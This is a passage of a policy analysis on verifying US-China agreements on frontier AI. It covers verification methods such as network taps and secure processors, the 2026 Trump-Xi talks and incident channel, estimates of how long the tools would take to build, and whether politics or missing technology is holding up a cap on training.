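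On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. They divide verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they see as complementary. An inspection or staff interview would count as oversight, a zero-knowledge proof as proof, and a network tap or secure processor as infrastructure.

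The mix of methods matters because each exposes different information. An inspector may see things that have nothing to do with the treaty. A proof can hide nearly everything except the answer, but it is only as good as the claim it proves. Monitoring equipment can work continuously, but the owner has to let a rival's device into the building or trust one that the two sides designed together. Shih and colleagues consider some methods more mature than others and do not present a finished scheme. They also discuss how the two countries could do research that both would trust, and want officials and industry to help work out what would be acceptable.

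IFP takes a different view of how early China needs to be involved. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments each develop verification technology at home, while using their AI dialogue to discuss which technologies they might accept and who would do the checking. IFP accepts that American government involvement could make other governments trust the tools less, and that ideally those governments would take part in the research or at least be able to follow it, but it considers speed more important. Developing the technology separately may save time at first, but if China refuses to install the result, the engineers will have to start again. Letting Chinese researchers review the designs from the beginning, without needing their approval for every decision, might be a better compromise.

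Whether rivals can safely do this research together depends on what it would reveal. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or help one side harm the other. They conclude that verification mechanisms may be suitable for cooperation. This seems right for much of the basic engineering. Designing a glass splitter that copies light from a cable, or a standard format for job records, would reveal almost nothing about anyone's AI models.

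Testing the equipment on a company's real cluster would reveal more about the company's methods. The records might show how efficiently it trains models and how it divides a model among its chips, which competitors would want to know. Researchers can avoid much of this exposure by using public models on university or government clusters, though they would learn less about how well the equipment works on the newest commercial systems.

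Research on how to defeat the equipment is the hardest to share. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to attack its proposed data centre and report the weaknesses they find. An agency that finds a way to fool a network tap might prefer to keep it secret, either to use against China's taps or because it also works on other equipment. Chinese agencies would have the same incentive. Each government would therefore have to assume that the other knew of attacks it had not disclosed, even after years of joint testing. Lucid intends to publish its results, which helps with weaknesses found through open research but would not reveal those that agencies keep secret.

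The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign policy institute, favours limited cooperation. It suggests that the United States and China share information about new threats and good ways to detect dangerous capabilities, especially methods of testing models for them, and reserve the most sensitive subjects for official talks. But a good test of whether a model can design a pathogen also gives anyone who wants to make one some idea of what to ask the model. Verification hardware may therefore be a safer subject for joint research than the evaluations that would accompany it.

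### One design or several

The field's fifty people cannot build everything at once, and they disagree about whether to concentrate on one design. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya argues that they should, because they have too little time to avoid choosing and a shared goal makes it easier to hire people and raise money. Cankaya bets on network taps and re-runs, and recommends that the field put much less effort into making complex chips that two rival governments can both trust.

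Amodo works on the same technology but wants many teams to build their own designs, each to verify specific claims, because nobody knows what a future agreement will require. Some tools can check several rules, while others are useful for only one. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most.

A rough calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that governments are equally likely to choose either of two rules. Suppose also that the field would have a 50% chance of finishing a single design in time if everyone worked on it, and that each half would have a 30% chance if the field were split in half.

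| Strategy | Chance of having a working tool for the chosen rule |
|---|---|
| One design that works for both rules | 50% |
| Two designs, one for each rule | 30% |
| One design that works for only one of the rules | 25% |

The numbers are invented, but many others would give the same order. Concentrating is clearly better if a single design can serve most of the rules governments might choose, and a mistake otherwise.

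Cankaya answers that the software that examines the recordings can change later without new hardware. This makes the design flexible for rules about what a data centre's models do. The argument is less convincing for a cap on training, where the methods are further behind. A design based on taps also cannot stop a prohibited run, so governments that later wanted hardware to enforce a limit would need something like the secure processors of Petrie and colleagues.

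It is also risky for everyone to rely on the same parts. If somebody discovers an easy way around network taps, a field that has built nothing else will have no alternative. Baker and colleagues want independent layers for this reason, but they are describing a finished system, and a small field may have to build the layers one after another.

IFP recommends that the consortium's members agree on one complete design for the verifiable data centre while DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund other approaches. This is the best plan if the funding arrives, since it could bring in people who don't work on verification today. Without it, the 50 existing specialists would have to staff both efforts.

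Some work is worth doing under either strategy. Lucid plans to publish its format for job records, its receipts and its methods of attack so that people with different designs can use them. Test sites are also useful for different designs, because engineers testing a new power meter or a new network tap need a rack of AI chips that they are allowed to break.

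## Research or politics: what holds up an agreement

Researchers who build verification tools expect governments to sign more ambitious agreements once they can verify compliance. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen between May and November 2026, but agreed to no limits on training AI models. People disagree about whether better tools would have changed that.

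### The talks of 2026

Expectations were low before the Washington summit in September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claiming that China wanted the same. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November, but it is unclear whether it has.

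Experts who spoke to VOA, a US government broadcaster, thought the channel might cover an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

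Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major.

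At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism for doing so, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

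Xi is interested in coordination but not in slowing down. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt AI governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). A Chinese state newspaper accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI industry, while Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" (Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*). On 2 December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology (Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026)).

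The United States also tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Exporters will need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that rents too much computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The limit equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). That many chips, at the 40% utilisation used in the earlier examples, would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

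Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their armed forces are negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. Progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about the memorandum, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### Which commitments need checking

| Measure | Would anyone need to verify it? |
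|---|---|
| AI dialogue | No, because each side can see whether the other attends |
| Incident channel | Only to find out whether the other side reports everything |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Yes, but neither government has explained how |
| American limits on remote access to chips | The United States has to check foreign data centres; China has promised nothing |

The military understanding is the promise a government would be most tempted to break. An expert at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents, and waiting for a human takes time.

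This is also the promise that verification research can help least. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Even a genuine record of an officer approving an attack would not show whether the officer had time to think about it. Inspectors would need access to military command systems to find out more, and neither country is likely to allow that.

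The two presidents therefore seem willing to agree to something they cannot check, at least when it is vague and nobody has to sign it. Keeping to a cap on training would require their countries to give up much more.

### The case for research

A government that stops a valuable training run needs to know that its rival has stopped too. Harack and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each fears that the other will cheat. They argue that verification can lead governments to accept deals they would otherwise reject. Their example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, after new ways of verifying missiles had widened the political options.

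The same report can also be cited for the opposite view, because it finds that many AI agreements need no speculative advances in verification. But most of the agreements that governments could verify today are agreements to cooperate, for example by pooling resources for a shared project or exchanging knowledge about risks. Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot verify rules on what data centres compute, which would include a cap on training, today but could after five years of serious effort.

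Research also has to start early because politics can change much faster than engineering. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, thinks that lasting AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. If a serious accident made both governments want a limit, they could probably agree on the principle within weeks, but they could not design, build and test the equipment to check it in that time. Research could therefore become the main obstacle later even if it is not now.

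### How long the tools would take

Published estimates range from weeks to eight years, largely because they refer to different tools:

| Source | Tool | Time | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Network taps and a small evaluation site | Weeks or months to install | A finished design and the owner's cooperation; works with existing chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Re-running parts of a training run | 1–5 years | The developer's records and computers that both sides trust |
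| Harack and colleagues | Checks on what data centres compute | Up to 5 years | Serious effort, new recording devices and a jointly verified data centre |
| Petrie and Aarne | Secure processors in most frontier AI chips | 3.7–7.9 years | Manufacturers' cooperation and the replacement of existing chips |
| Ansari | Other mechanisms built into chips | 5.5–8 years | The same |

Cankaya's figure is a design target rather than a forecast, and it leaves out the time needed to develop and test the equipment. The longest estimates are for tools that require new chips.

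The five-year figure depends on "serious effort", and a field of about 50 people with no agreed design probably does not qualify, so the five years may not have started yet. Governments would also have to negotiate who could enter whose data centres, and similar disputes over the nuclear test ban lasted much longer than five years.

The tools also have to detect smaller runs over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 4 × 10^23, slightly less than volunteers used to train Covenant-72B over the internet. Harack and colleagues allow for this better than most, because they assume that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many small data centres. That makes their estimate more credible, but inspectors would still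 have to find the small data centres.

### The case for politics

Better tools will not help if governments do not want an agreement. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate the industry at home, and that it currently prefers not to regulate at all. It also says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The UN cannot overrule either country.

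The public statements of 2026 support this view. Trump objected to global regulation itself, not to the difficulty of verifying a limit on training. Gao objected that restrictions would hold back development, and a perfect verification system would not change that. Even the military memorandum has been slow, although governments have been making agreements about accidents between ships and aircraft for decades without new technology.

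VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. The United States wants to keep its lead, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have something to lose from a limit.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, raises a more basic objection. It argues that arms control methods, which count and cap weapons, do not fit AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. The American chip restrictions are a good counterexample. They count and cap computing power, even when a company spreads its work over several linked data centres. They also rely largely on records of customers' identities and need no new hardware, so a government that wants a rule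 badly enough is evidently willing to start with imperfect checks.

But the United States gives up little of its own AI development under those restrictions, so it can tolerate some evasion. Under a treaty, it would have to stop some of its own training in the belief that China had stopped too. The restrictions show that governments can write and enforce a limit on computing power, but they are little guide to how good the checks on a mutual limit would have to be.

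The deadlock that Chatham House describes is also partly technical. If China objects because inspectors would see its model weights, researchers could design checks that keep the weights hidden. They have no comparable answer to America's objection, so politics better explains the American position. China's position would be a fairer test of what research can do.

### Checks that undermine consent

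Verification could also make an agreement less likely. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, but each would get some warning of what the other was about to build. Daley sees a vicious circle in such an arrangement:

1. To check a run, a monitor may ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work.
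2. The inspected government worries about spying and restricts the monitor's access.
3. The other government becomes less certain that the first is complying.
4. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
5. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Advances in AI could speed this up. A government that hands over apparently harmless data today has to consider what a better AI system might learn from it in five years. Daley concludes that a more powerful monitor can leave less room for agreement.

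This problem predates AI. Daley cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise from outside and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of commercial secrets. Like a silo, a large AI data centre is easy to see, but its use is as hard to determine as a fermenter's.

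The argument is convincing about the direction of the risk, but Daley has no evidence of its size. Better seismology had the opposite effect during the test ban talks, because it led the United States to ask for fewer inspections. That precedent may not be very reassuring, since seismologists could take many of their measurements from outside the Soviet Union.

Spying is one possible harm, and control is another. Chips that need regular licences, like those Petrie and colleagues propose, would give whoever issues the licences power over everyone else's computing.

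False assurance is harder to avoid. A developer can stay below a cap and still produce a more dangerous model by using better algorithms, or by giving the finished model more computation for each problem. After several years of reports of compliance, a government might spend less on its own intelligence or on defences against dangerous AI, and be worse off than if it had never signed. A verifier could reduce this risk by stating exactly what each report covers, but politicians would have a strong incentive to present a "pass" as proof that the other country's AI was safe.

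### Releasing only the result

The best way to address the worry about spying is to build checks that release only an agreed answer, such as the jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose or Cankaya's sealed evaluation site. Checks could then be made stronger without exposing more secrets.

Daley accepts the aim and calls it *filterability*. The inspected government should be able to confirm what the monitor collected, kept and passed on without trusting the inspector's promises. But nobody has shown that this works for a whole treaty against a hostile state. The evidence Daley cites covers six limited tasks. And no design can stop an intelligence agency from combining the monitor's answers with satellite images, company hiring and other information.

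Monitoring could release very little information. If a monitored data centre reported only "pass" or "fail" once a month, its reports would contain at most 12 bits of information a year. But a prohibited run on 32,000 chips could reach 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP before the first report. Weekly reports would reduce that to 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP and contain at most 52 bits a year, which is still far too little to copy a model.

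A few bits can nevertheless matter a great deal. In Daley's own example, the rival learns from each declaration when a country is about to train one of its largest models. This is valuable intelligence, and sharing it is the purpose of the agreement. Better engineering can protect the model weights and training methods, but it cannot hide what the two governments have agreed to share. A government that considers this information too sensitive therefore has a political objection rather than a technical one.

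### What would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would be to propose a rule that governments can already check reasonably well, such as a promise to notify each other of every data centre with more than 100,000 H100s. Satellites can find sites that large unless the owner goes to great lengths to hide them. If both governments accepted this rule but refused a cap on training until better tools existed, research would look like the obstacle. If they refused even the notification, it would be hard to blame missing technology. The 2026 summits produced no such promise, which suggests that politics is the obstacle, though this is only weak evidence if neither side proposed one.

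Officials' response to a successful demonstration would also be informative. Suppose a monitoring system survives a year of attacks by an independent team. If negotiators then start arguing about detection rates and the number of inspections, the demonstration has probably removed a real obstacle. If they repeat that regulation would hold back their industry, it has not. If they object that the system reveals too much, even though the tests found almost no leakage, the third explanation becomes more plausible.

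That last objection could also be an excuse. The two governments could make excuses harder by agreeing before the tests on what the system must detect and how much it may reveal. If a government kept raising its standards after the system had met them, it would show that its doubts were not mainly technical. Daley recommends joint testing of this kind before negotiating positions harden, and points to a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban.

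Verification research is cheap by government standards, so leaders who wanted an agreement and thought only missing tools prevented it would have a strong reason to fund those tools. The field's small size therefore suggests that politics is part of the reason research is slow. The governments could also let researchers from both countries, like those who wrote the Safe AI Forum's paper, test equipment together on real clusters. Refusing would be a sign of distrust, but not necessarily of opposition to an agreement, because security officials may worry about what the tests would reveal.

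A serious AI accident would probably provide the clearest evidence of whether research or politics is holding up an agreement. If the two governments then signed a limit within months and relied on satellites, inspections and informants to check it, the more advanced tools would not have been essential. If they both wanted a limit but could not agree on how to check it, the researchers would have been right that an agreement depends on better verification technology.

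The incident channel offers an earlier and much safer test. For it to work, each government has to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Neither step needs a new chip or a network tap, so if the channel is still not operating at the end of 2027, a shortage of verification research will not be the reason.
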